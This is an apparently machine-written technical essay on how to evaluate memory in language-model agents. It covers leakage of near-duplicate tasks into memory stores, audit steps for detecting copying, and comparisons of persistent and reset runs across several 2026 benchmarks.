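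On the full benchmark, the agent solved 35.5% of tasks, against 15.0% for a baseline without memory that saw the web pages in the same format. The researchers then picked one random task per template, so that no two tasks shared a template, and ran both agents again. The agent with memory scored 33.2% and the baseline 20.5%. The agent's lead over the baseline fell from 20.5 percentage points to 12.7.

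This is fairly strong evidence that the routines helped across templates. The drop of about eight points is harder to attribute to the missing siblings, because the selected tasks were also easier for the baseline, and there were only about 200 of them, so the agent had far less experience to learn from. The percentages are now out of date, but the check is still useful.

### Similar inputs, similar outputs

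A leak matters only if the agent uses what it retrieves. Xiong and colleagues studied this in three agents, mostly with GPT-4o-mini. One writes code to answer questions about patient records, one plans a car's path, and one identifies types of network attack. The more closely a new task resembled the retrieved ones, the more closely the agent's output resembled the retrieved outputs, which the researchers call the *experience-following property*.

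The correlation does not by itself prove copying. Similar traffic situations usually call for similar paths, so an agent that worked out every path from scratch would also show this correlation. The researchers also plotted running averages, and both similarities could rise over a run just because the store was growing. An evaluator could test for copying more directly with paired contexts, by changing the solution in the retrieved case and checking whether the agent's output changes too.

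The effects of wrong cases are more informative. The researchers started each agent with 100 to 180 stored cases and compared four rules for adding new ones. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent solved.

| Rule for adding cases | Patient records | Driving | Network attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add nothing | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Add everything | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Add what a language model approves | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
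| Add only correct solutions | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

Adding everything made two of the agents clearly worse than adding nothing. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to *error propagation*, in which an agent imitates a wrong solution, the system stores the result as a new case, and later tasks retrieve it. The last rule prevents this, but the researchers simulated a human judge by comparing each output with the correct answer. A benchmark score obtained this way includes help from the answers to earlier test tasks, which the controls in *EvoWeave* exclude.

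These results mean that an audit can't rule out copying just because an agent's average gain is modest. Correct copies may raise its score on some tasks while wrong ones lower it on others. The *Mem-π* paper sorts the 165 WebArena test tasks by which methods solved them. Simple retrieval solved 18 tasks that the agent without memory had failed, but failed 13 that that agent had solved, for a net gain of five.

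### When the objects change

Krishnan (2025), in *A Benchmark for Procedural Memory Retrieval in Language Agents*, tested memory search without an agent. A good search for "clean a salt shaker and put it in a drawer" should find a stored case of cleaning an apple and putting it in a cabinet, because the procedure is the same. Krishnan built stores of 78 and 336 cases from the simulated household tasks in ALFWorld, then compared searches for tasks with familiar objects and tasks with objects that appeared nowhere in the store.

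He measures the loss as a *generalisation gap*:

$$\text{Gap} = \frac{\text{MAP}_{\text{seen}} - \text{MAP}_{\text{unseen}}}{\text{MAP}_{\text{seen}}}.$$

Mean average precision (MAP) is a standard score for how near the top of a list a search ranks the relevant items. If MAP fell from 0.8 with familiar objects to 0.5 with new ones, the gap would be 0.375, which is the drop divided by the score with familiar objects. Searches based on text vectors did well with familiar objects and much worse with new ones, and the ranking of the methods reversed. Searches over object-free summaries such as "locate heating appliance, heat item" were far more stable. Krishnan concludes that the vectors represent a procedure largely as an unordered bag of words.

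The first comparison had only 18 tasks of each kind, and the store held fewer relevant cases for the tasks with new objects, which would lower scores on those tasks even with a perfect search. Krishnan therefore built a second set of 40 tasks, each with at least eight relevant cases. He tested only one small text-embedding model, so larger ones may do better.

Renaming the objects in a test task can stop a copying agent from finding the task's near-duplicate, which makes renaming a useful test. But an evaluator who searches for near-duplicates with the same kind of text vectors as the agent will also miss cases that share a procedure but use different words. The search can also wrongly match tasks such as heating an apple and cooling an apple, which have nearly the same vectors but differ in the key step.

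### Removing related cases from the store

Kim and colleagues built a shared store from the successful attempts of more than 30 models and let 34 models draw on it. They then restricted what the models could retrieve. ALFWorld has six task types, such as heating an object and putting it somewhere. In WebArena, each template counts as a task type.

| What the models could retrieve | ALFWorld (274 tasks) | WebArena (47 tasks) |
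| --- | --- | --- |
| Everything in the store | 64.6% | 29.8% |
| Same task type only | 63.1% | 27.7% |
| Other task types only | 59.9% | 19.2% |

Without retrieval, the models solved 47.1% of the ALFWorld tasks. Cases from other task types alone therefore added 12.8 points, compared with 17.5 for the whole store. This shows that the models did not benefit only from cases of the same type. It is weaker evidence of transfer to new kinds of task, because ALFWorld's task types are so similar. An agent heating or cooling an apple has to find it, carry it to an appliance and then put it in the right place. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that training and test tasks may share room layouts.

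On WebArena, by contrast, removing siblings reduced the number of successes by more than a third, though this was a difference of only about five tasks in a sample of 47. The researchers chose these 47 of the 88 test tasks because the store contained at least one sibling for each. The paper gives no score without retrieval for them, so the 19.2% success rate after removing siblings may be no better than the rate with no memory.

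They also tested a store that contained solutions to the test tasks themselves, using only one model, GPT-OSS 20B, and one run.

| Benchmark | No retrieval | Normal store | Store with solutions to the test tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALFWorld | 20.1% | 34.3% | 38.7% |
| WebArena | 16.6% | 20.0% | 40.4% |

On WebArena, the solutions doubled the model's success rate. On ALFWorld, they added only 4.4 points to the result with the normal store, perhaps because that store already contained cases nearly as useful. In both benchmarks, the model still failed about 60% of tasks for which a working solution was available. A weak agent may be unable to use even an exact match, so a low score is poor evidence that the store is clean.

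Kim and colleagues excluded these solutions from their main experiments so that the gains would reflect transfer between tasks rather than leakage from near-duplicates. This removed exact matches, but the siblings stayed in the WebArena store.

### Plain retrieval as a baseline

Many memory systems not only store and search text but also extract facts, write summaries or build graphs. Comparing them only with an agent that has no memory can't show whether these extra steps produced the gains, because a simple search might have produced them too. *Memory Tax* (He, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2026) found that earlier work often left out the comparison with simple search. It compared 11 memory systems with plain retrieval from the raw history, using three models and three benchmarks of questions about long conversations.

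Of the 99 resulting comparisons, the memory systems won 22 against a single plain search and only nine against a plain search that could run twice per question. The single search is the fairer comparison because the researchers matched the amount of text each system could retrieve to it. The systems answered some questions that plain search missed, but they usually failed on a larger number that it answered. On several other memory benchmarks, even matching rare keywords was enough for more than half of the questions.

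These benchmarks test recall of conversations, so the result does not carry over directly to agents that act. On ALFWorld, Kim and colleagues found that similarity search alone raised success from 47.1% to 55.1%, and a trained ranking of the search results raised it to 64.3%, so choosing the most similar case was evidently not the best use of that store. The ranking relied heavily on which model had produced a case and on its length. On WebArena, no ranking method led to more solved tasks than plain similarity search.

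### The audit, step by step

An audit needs the store as it was at the time of each test task, because many agents add to it as they go.

1. *Trace the origin of every item.* The evaluator records the template, generator and seed of each stored case, or the source document if there is no template. *Delivered, Not Used* found the leaked repairs by matching the cards to public records of software changes. Text similarity might have missed them, since an alternative fix can look quite different from the accepted one.

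2. *Measure the similarity between the store and the test set.* For each test task, the evaluator finds the closest stored item. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) gives a good model for this step, although it audits training data. It compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items by looking for identical passages, searching for near-duplicates and assessing their meaning. An audit of a memory store should compare the solutions as well as the instructions, because the agent will see both.

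3. *Score the agent by similarity band.* The evaluator groups the test tasks by their closest match and compares success with and without memory in each group. The comparison has to be within groups, since tasks with close matches may also be easier.

4. *Remove every item that shares a template with the test task, and run the test again.* A smaller store can lower the score by itself. On ALFWorld, success rose steadily with the size of the store. The evaluator should therefore also remove an equal number of unrelated items in a separate run.

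5. *Compare random and similarity-only retrieval.* If random cases help as much as similar ones, the agent is probably learning general habits or the right format for its commands. If similarity-only retrieval does as well as the full system, the rest of the system adds nothing to the score.

6. *Score a policy that only copies.* This policy uses no model. It finds the most similar stored task and replays its actions:

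$$\pi_{\text{copy}}(q) = e_{i^*}, \qquad i^* = \arg\max_i\, \text{sim}(q, q_i).$$

A second version can fill in names and numbers from the new task. Doing so would have solved the problem with the top three search terms. If these policies solve a task, an agent could have solved it without understanding it.

Researchers already report parts of this procedure. *M⋆* (2026), for example, gives the *Jaccard similarity* between stored and test items, which is the number of content words they share divided by the number of different content words the two contain in total. The closest match between any two items was 0.37, and the medians were between 0.06 and 0.12. These values make verbatim copying unlikely, but items with low similarity can still be solved by the same steps. "Put a clean mug in the cabinet" and "rinse a plate and store it on the shelf" both involve putting away a clean item, yet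 they have no content words in common. "List the top 2 search terms in my store" and the same request for the top 3 share five of seven content words, which gives 0.71.

The similarity bands in step 3 show only a correlation, because the tasks in each band also differ in other ways. *MemTransfer* (2026) avoids this problem in a test where an agent navigates a simulated warehouse with the help of a remembered route. It keeps the test episode fixed and changes where the remembered route began: at the same place, at the same place but facing the other way, nearby, or far away. Any difference in success must then come from the memory or from chance.

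Changes in the environment can also make copying fail. In ScienceWorld, a set of text-based science tasks, objects and requirements change between episodes, so a stored sequence of actions may no longer work. *Actions Should EARN Their Credit* (2026) uses these changes to test whether an agent has learned from experience or is replaying a fixed route. After ten episodes, its method averaged 87.3 on an electrical conductivity task, compared with 19.0 for a simple memory baseline. Both scored 100 on a melting task, so that result gives little evidence of whether the new method does more than reuse what it stored.

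The following invented results show how an evaluator might interpret an audit of 200 test tasks.

| Similarity of closest stored task | Tasks | No memory | With memory | Copying policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Above 0.9 | 120 | 40% | 80% | 75% |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 50 | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Below 0.7 | 30 | 40% | 40% | 0% |

Memory raises the overall score from 40% to 66.5%, or 53 more tasks. Of these, 48 have a near-duplicate in the store, and the copying policy could account for most of them. The other five come from the middle band, and the agent gains nothing where the store has no close match. The no-memory column matters because ALFWorld and WebArena have been public for years, so a model may recall some of their tasks from training. Cleaning the store does not remove that recall.

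### Is reuse what memory is for?

A developer could reply that reusing near-identical cases is the whole purpose of a memory store. Customers at a support desk ask the same questions every week, and an agent that reused last week's answer would be doing its job. A test without near-duplicates would then measure an ability that the developer never promised.

This reply is right about a claim such as "this memory makes the agent more successful at work like this". *PlugMem* tests siblings for that reason, and the WorkArena result in *Mem-π* supports a claim about new instances of 33 familiar procedures. Such a claim still needs plain retrieval as a baseline, because without it the developer cannot credit the gain to a more elaborate system. Near-duplicates must also be about as common in the benchmark as in the work the claim describes. Kim and colleagues consider exact matches rare when many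 independent agents share a store, but a single company's help desk may see them every day.

The similarity bands make it possible to correct for this difference. In the invented audit, memory adds 40 points in the top band, 10 in the middle and none at the bottom. Suppose that only 10% of the real work has a near-duplicate in the store, 30% falls in the middle band and 60% has no close match. The expected gain is then

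$$0.1 \times 40 + 0.3 \times 10 + 0.6 \times 0 = 7 \text{ points},$$

compared with 26.5 on the benchmark.

The reply does not show that an agent adapts to new situations. After an update, the most similar ticket in the store may contain the old answer, and the stale-evidence tests show that such a ticket can easily mislead a model. A gain over an agent that starts each task with an empty store does not show adaptation either, because an agent that only copied stored answers would show the same gain. The relevant evidence comes from tasks whose solutions the agent could not have copied, and in the invented audit, memory does not improve the agent's performance on those tasks.

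## Long task sequences: comparing agents that keep their experience with agents that are reset

An audit shows which tasks an agent could have solved by copying from its memory store. It does not show how much the agent's own experience helps over a long run of related work. To measure that, an evaluator can run the same agent through the same stream of tasks twice. In the *persistent* run, the agent keeps its history, notes and files from one task to the next. In the *reset* run, the evaluator wipes them before every task. The *gain* is the difference in score:

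$$g_t = r_t^{\text{kept}} - r_t^{\text{reset}},$$

where $r_t$ is the agent's score on task $t$.

### What the gain removes

Whatever makes a task easy or hard for a particular agent affects both runs, so it cancels out of the gain. This includes anything the agent can recall from training without help. If an agent at the support desk knew from training that `hold` now closes tickets, it would handle all 20 solved tickets correctly in both runs, and its gain would be zero.

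The four agents from the original example all type `close` first. If they keep their experience, each gets 19 of the 20 tickets right. If the evaluator wipes their memory before every ticket, each always types `close` and gets none right. All four have the same gain of 19 tickets, although only one of them infers anything. The recalling agent gains because it needs to see one odd status before it recognises the template, and each reset removes that clue. So the comparison rules out recall that needs no clue from the context as the source of the gain, but not recall that depends on one.

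### Six kinds of work with hidden structure

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) applied this design to bug fixing, database queries, sales forecasting, radio monitoring, survival estimates for a fictional disease, and poker. The tasks in each stream share structure that the agent can discover only by working on them. In the database stream, for example, the agent answers 40 questions about product reviews and loses credit for each exploratory query. The column names are obscure, and prices are in cents for electronics but dollars for other products.

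After question 20, a migration adds a column with updated electronics prices to the database but leaves the old column in place. A query that worked before still runs, but it now returns outdated prices without an error. An agent in real use could easily encounter stale evidence of this kind.

To compare different kinds of work, Asawa and colleagues divide the average gain by the most that the agent could have gained:

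$$\hat g = \frac{\bar r^{\,\text{kept}} - \bar r^{\,\text{reset}}}{r_{\max} - \bar r^{\,\text{reset}}}.$$

An agent that averages 0.40 out of 1 when it is reset and 0.55 when it keeps its experience has a normalised gain of $0.15/0.60$, or 25%. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in the context and no special memory software, reached 25.4%.

The main finding is that plain history outperforms dedicated memory systems. The table shows the normalised gain, in percent, for models the researchers tested with more than one of these systems. The notepad is a set of notes that the model rewrites as it works, Mem0 extracts and retrieves individual memories, and ACE maintains a playbook.

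| System | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full history | 20.1 | 25.4 | 6.2 |
| Notepad | 7.8 | 18.2 | 9.4 |
| Mem0 | 20.2 | – | – |
| ACE | 8.6 | – | – |

The finding holds for ACE and for two of the three notepads. But Mem0 ties with full history on gain, and Gemini did slightly better with the notepad than with full history. Mem0's normalised reward, which compares every system with the same fixed baseline, was lower than full history's (15.1% against 20.1%), though the margins of error overlap. In the database stream, Mem0 had a clearly larger gain than full history with the same model. It is therefore fairer to say that full history is hard to beat than that memory systems do worse.

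A large gain can also come from a bad baseline. In the survival task, Sonnet with the notepad had the largest gain of all 12 systems and the lowest score. Its total rose from about −1.58 to −0.78 with experience, but its predictions were still worse than predicting the study's overall average for every group of patients, which scores zero. Evaluators should therefore report the score alongside the gain.

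The baselines are also noisy. Asawa and colleagues ran the persistent agents five times but each reset agent only once per stream, and their error margins for the gain leave out the noise in that single run. In poker, GPT-5.4 without experience won 81 big blinds (the unit of betting) over 120 hands in one system and 142 in another. Some of that difference may be due to the systems, but some is probably luck.

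### Which explanations fit these gains

The explanations that remain possible differ between streams. In radio monitoring, the agent receives 90 scans and must report every channel in a band, including channels that are currently silent. With full history, GPT-5.4 raised its total from 19.8 to 46.2 out of 90. An agent could get much of this improvement using memory and very little inference, by copying its last report and adding any channel that newly appears.

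One sales forecast looks more like recency-only behaviour. After a score of 0.945, the agent decided it had overpredicted sales of a bed frame in New York and submitted a flat forecast with 228 sales in 2039. After the next score, 0.936, it decided it had underpredicted the same product and raised its forecast for 2039 to 499. It more than doubled the forecast after a change of 0.009 in a score that covered 75 predictions. Asawa and colleagues chose this case as an illustration, so it does not show how often agents do this.

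Poker contains recurring regimes. An opponent who calls every bet plays hands 1 to 20 and returns for hands 51 to 60, and a loose, aggressive opponent also returns. Five of the 12 systems won less with their experience than without it. The gain over the whole stream doesn't show whether an agent remembered a returning opponent. Testing that would require the matched control from the ten-arm example, with a new, equally exploitable opponent replacing the returning one in half of the runs.

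Asawa and colleagues split the gain into two parts. *Stability* is the part from the first task after each change, when the agent has only experience from before the change. *Plasticity* is the part from all later tasks. GPT-5.4 with full history had almost no stability, which suggests it mostly learned each new situation from scratch. But the formula weights each part by its number of tasks, and there are far fewer first tasks than later ones, so stability would be small even for an agent that remembered a great deal.

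### Faster starts, similar finishes

In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) ran the comparison on machine-learning research. An agent had 30 minutes to build a model for a dataset, could submit any number of versions, and selected one. The researchers then scored every version on hidden data. They tested five agents on nine families of three to five related tasks, such as forecasting electricity use at different stations, and gave the datasets neutral names so that the agents would not recognise them.

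They measured three gains, all on a 100-point scale. One compares the first valid solution, and another compares the final one. The third, which they call *time-convergence*, compares the best score so far, averaged over the whole 30 minutes, counting the score as zero until the first valid solution.

| Agent | Time-convergence | First solution | Final solution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K3 | +21.3 | +1.8 | +0.4 |
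| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +20.9 | +7.0 | +7.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +7.5 | +1.3 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +6.1 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | +3.0 | +3.0 | +0.2 |

Experience made every agent faster, but only Sonnet's final solutions were clearly better on average. Two of the nine families account for most of Sonnet's gain. Apart from three repeats with GPT-5.6 Sol, each comparison is based on a single pair of runs.

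An agent can show a time-convergence gain without finding a better solution, simply by submitting one sooner. If two runs each submit one solution that scores 80 points, one after 3 minutes and the other after 12, their averages over 30 minutes are 72 and 48. Kimi K3 submitted its first valid solution after 9.5 minutes on average with its experience and after 18.7 minutes without it. At a typical score of about 73, this time difference alone adds around 22 points, which is roughly Kimi's whole gain. When Qin and colleagues removed the differences in both the timing and the quality of the first solutions, no agent still had an advantage from keeping its experience.

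Much of the head start probably comes from keeping working code. On one electricity task, Sonnet noted that the new data had the same structure as the last task's and reused its code, but refitted the models and dropped one that now performed badly. Its first solution was better than the reset agent's final one. The run involved both copying a procedure and inference from new evidence.

### Matched and shuffled memories

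Qin and colleagues also tested whether the content of the experience matters. On five energy-forecasting tasks, four agents started every task in a fresh session and could carry over only *insight cards*, short notes that an agent writes about its experiments. In the matched condition, the agent received cards from earlier tasks in the same stream. In the shuffled condition, the cards came from another stream, and a third condition had no cards. The table gives average differences over the four tasks after the first.

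| Agent | Final solution: matched cards against none | Final solution: shuffled cards against none | First solution: matched against shuffled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | +0.2 | −0.8 | +2.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +0.3 | +3.5 | +3.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +14.7 | +14.9 | −2.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | +5.0 | +4.8 | +5.9 |

In the shuffled condition, cards from another stream helped Sonnet just as much as cards from its own. Without that condition, its 14.7 points would look like strong evidence that it had learned from related tasks. Similarly, Kwon and colleagues found that models improved about as much with random scores in their context as with true ones.

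If shuffling the memories removes the gain, the gain came from relevant content rather than extra text. If the gain remains, the cause is harder to identify. In Qin and colleagues' examples, the shuffled cards came from other forecasting tasks, such as weekly health data and daily exchange rates, so they may have contained good general advice about forecasting. A fourth condition, with equally long text on an unrelated subject, would separate the effect of general advice from that of a longer prompt. With only four tasks per agent, the smaller differences in the table could easily be due to chance.

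Matched cards gave three of the four agents a better first solution. On a solar-power task, one agent's cards suggested a model built around a repeating daily pattern. The agent checked the new data, found that the pattern repeated every 288 steps rather than every 96, and changed the setting. The error of its first solution was 0.54, compared with 1.41 with shuffled cards. This is a good example of in-context adaptation because the agent took a hypothesis from old evidence and corrected it using the current data.

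In another case, however, a near-match in memory made the agent faster and more confident but its result slightly worse. Sonnet read cards about a very similar energy dataset, concluded that they described "this exact dataset", and adopted the type of model they recommended. It had a valid solution after 9 minutes, compared with 21 with shuffled cards, but its final error was higher (0.588, against 0.543 with shuffled cards and 0.538 with no cards).

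### Changing the order of the tasks

In the research streams, the tasks always came in the same order, so a gain may depend on a lucky sequence, such as an easy task that happens to introduce the method needed for the next one. Asawa and colleagues reduce this risk by changing the order of tasks between runs, except where the task designer fixed it. They keep the order of the regimes, however, so an agent could still benefit from a regime order that happens to suit it.

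If the gain from keeping experience persists across many random task orders, the evaluator can rule out the effect of one particular order. The agent could still be copying from earlier tasks, because the stream still contains tasks from the same template. It could also be relying only on recent tasks, if all the tasks share one rule that any recent task reveals.

A deliberate task order is more informative than a random one. The bug-fixing stream in *Continual Learning Bench* presents nine issues from one code repository and then ten from another. Alternating between the repositories would keep the total experience the same but separate tasks from the same repository with an unrelated one. An agent that relies on its last task would then lose most of its gain, unlike one that looks further back.

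### Why one final score is not enough

An agent's memory can help with the tasks in a stream but be of little use afterwards. Dong, Wang and colleagues (*Is One Score Enough?*, 2026) tested for this with SeqMem-Eval, a set of measures for memory systems that grow during a run. They pause the stream to test the current memory on tasks from outside the stream and on tasks the model has already seen.

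Results on the separate tasks were very different from those on the stream. On APIBench, a benchmark of calls to software libraries, the small model Qwen3-8B answered 64.5% of the stream correctly without memory and 80.8% with a system called G-Memory. This 16-point advantage disappeared on the separate tasks, where the model scored 67.8% without memory and 67.5% with the final memory.

Extra attempts can also inflate the score on the stream. One version of the memory method ExpeL allows several tries at each task, and another allows only one. On engineering questions, the version with several tries scored higher on the stream (67.2% against 53.6%) but lower on the separate questions (54.2% against 58.3%). Most of its lead on the stream evidently came from retrying.

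To see what later experience does to earlier tasks, Dong and colleagues measure *backward transfer*, which is the average change in accuracy on a task after $k$ further updates to the memory:

$$\text{BWT}(k) = \frac{1}{T-k}\sum_{t=1}^{T-k}\big[\text{Acc}(x_t; M_{t+k}) - \text{Acc}(x_t; M_t)\big].$$

Here $x_t$ is task $t$, $M_t$ is the memory when the agent first encounters it, and $T$ is the length of the stream. With $k = 1$, the model repeats a task immediately after the system stores the task and its feedback. Even then, accuracy often rose by less than 5 percentage points, and sometimes it fell. A system that kept only the most recent cases could have negative backward transfer once the old task had dropped out of its window, as expected of recency-only memory. Backward transfer stayed near zero for a system that searched for similar cases.

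These measures work only if the old answers are still right. After a shift, an agent should stop giving some of its old answers, and SeqMem-Eval would count that as forgetting. To use it in a changing environment, an evaluator would have to score the old tasks under the current rules.

### Where the memory fails

Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, divide the decline of long-running agents into four kinds. In *compression*, the memory loses details as the system rewrites it. In *interference*, similar entries crowd out the right one. *Revision* failures occur when the agent gives a value that has since changed, and *maintenance* failures follow an event such as replacing the model that manages the memory. Their benchmark, AgingBench, runs ten memory systems through 50 simulated sessions and asks about facts from earlier ones. These are the losses for four of the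 systems with GPT-6 Luna:

| Memory system | Facts no longer stored | Accuracy lost to similar entries (points) | Changed facts answered with an old value | Extra facts lost after replacing the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain retrieval from the full history | 0% | 37 | 54% | 0% |
| Notes that the model manages itself | 9% | 3 | 6% | 18% |
| A summary that the model keeps consolidating | 97% | 17 | 4% | −1% |
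| Mem0 | 8% | 18 | 35% | 1% |

The consolidated summary rarely produced an old value, but by the end it had lost nearly all the facts in the test. This was a more extreme case of the excessive deletion in Murshed's experiments.

Zhu and colleagues find where an agent fails by replacing parts of the system with ideal ones. They run the agent normally, then with a perfect search of its own store, and finally with the relevant passages of the original history placed in the context. If accuracy were 50%, 70% and 90% in the three runs, search would account for 20 points of error, storage for another 20, and the model's use of the evidence for the last 10. This matters for judging adaptation because only the last 10 points would reflect how the model reasons from what it sees.

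The review *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) proposes a similar breakdown into four checks: whether the memory still holds the experience, whether the experience reaches the model, whether the model uses it, and whether the result improves. The perfect search and the supplied passages help with the earlier checks, and the comparison between persistent and reset runs addresses the last. An agent that only copies would pass all four if the right log were in its store. The review also recommends testing retention, adaptation to change and transfer to other tasks, and separating real improvement from the effect of adding more context. Using shuffled memories of equal length is one way to separate the two.

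### Experience in the context or in the weights

An agent that runs for months could also learn by updating its weights. Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, compared the two ways of learning with a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 109 tasks from a code repository, a suite of apps, a simulated laboratory and a database. They ran the tasks in five random orders in each environment. The agent made 16 attempts at each task, and the researchers scored them before it could learn from that task.

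The agent succeeded 28.8% of the time without any adaptation. Keeping earlier attempts word for word in the context, along with the feedback on them, raised this to 49.4% under the best rule for choosing which attempts to keep. Adding GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that makes the model more likely to repeat the better attempts at a task, brought the average to 51.6%. Most of the improvement therefore came without changing the weights, and it is unlikely to be the result of one lucky sequence because the tasks were run in five different orders.

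The records of the agent's actions support two explanations. With earlier attempts in its context, the agent looked up less about its environment and finished sooner, as it would if it had learned the environment. But it also often skipped inspecting the current task and checking its work, as it would if it had copied a past solution. Adding GRPO partly restored the checks without bringing back the extra lookups.

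Success rates alone would not reveal this habit, which could cause errors after the environment changes. In the database environment, the agent repairs faulty queries and may examine the database before it submits an answer. If a column's meaning had changed since the last task, an agent that didn't examine the database would have no chance to notice. The environments in this comparison did not change their rules partway through, so the 20-point gain is evidence of transfer between related tasks, not of recovery after a change.

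### Realism against attribution

Long streams are useful because they resemble the work people want agents to do. Experts in each field checked that the tasks in *Continual Learning Bench* were realistic, and the agents had to decide for themselves what to remember. But a gain can combine inference, working code, general advice and copied answers, and long runs are too expensive to repeat often. A single comparison in the ten-arm problem can isolate the use of old evidence, but the problem is unlike the work agents are deployed to do.

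The two kinds of test agree well on outdated information. Agents using plain retrieval in AgingBench gave an old value for 54% to 69% of changed facts, depending on the model. An ordinary search failed at a similar rate in Murshed's much simpler test. Results from long streams also support He and colleagues' finding that elaborate memory systems often fail to beat simple ones, though Mem0's results in the database stream are an exception.

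The results conflict most clearly for Claude Opus 5, which learned well from earlier episodes in the text games of Li and colleagues, but whose experience made its final solutions slightly worse in the research streams. The most likely reason is that the games hid rules that a player could learn only over several episodes, whereas each research task came with enough data for a reset agent to work out the answer within 30 minutes. A small gain in a long stream is therefore weak evidence that an agent cannot learn from experience, unless the evaluator has checked that the experience contained information that the current task did not provide.

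An evaluator can also combine the two approaches by branching a realistic run. In the database stream, for example, they could save the agent's state after question 20 and continue it in several copies after the migration. One copy would keep all its notes, one would keep none, one would have notes of the same length about a different database, and one would lose only the note about the old price column. All the copies would face the same questions. Over enough runs, the difference in performance between the first copy and the last would measure the effect of that one stale note.
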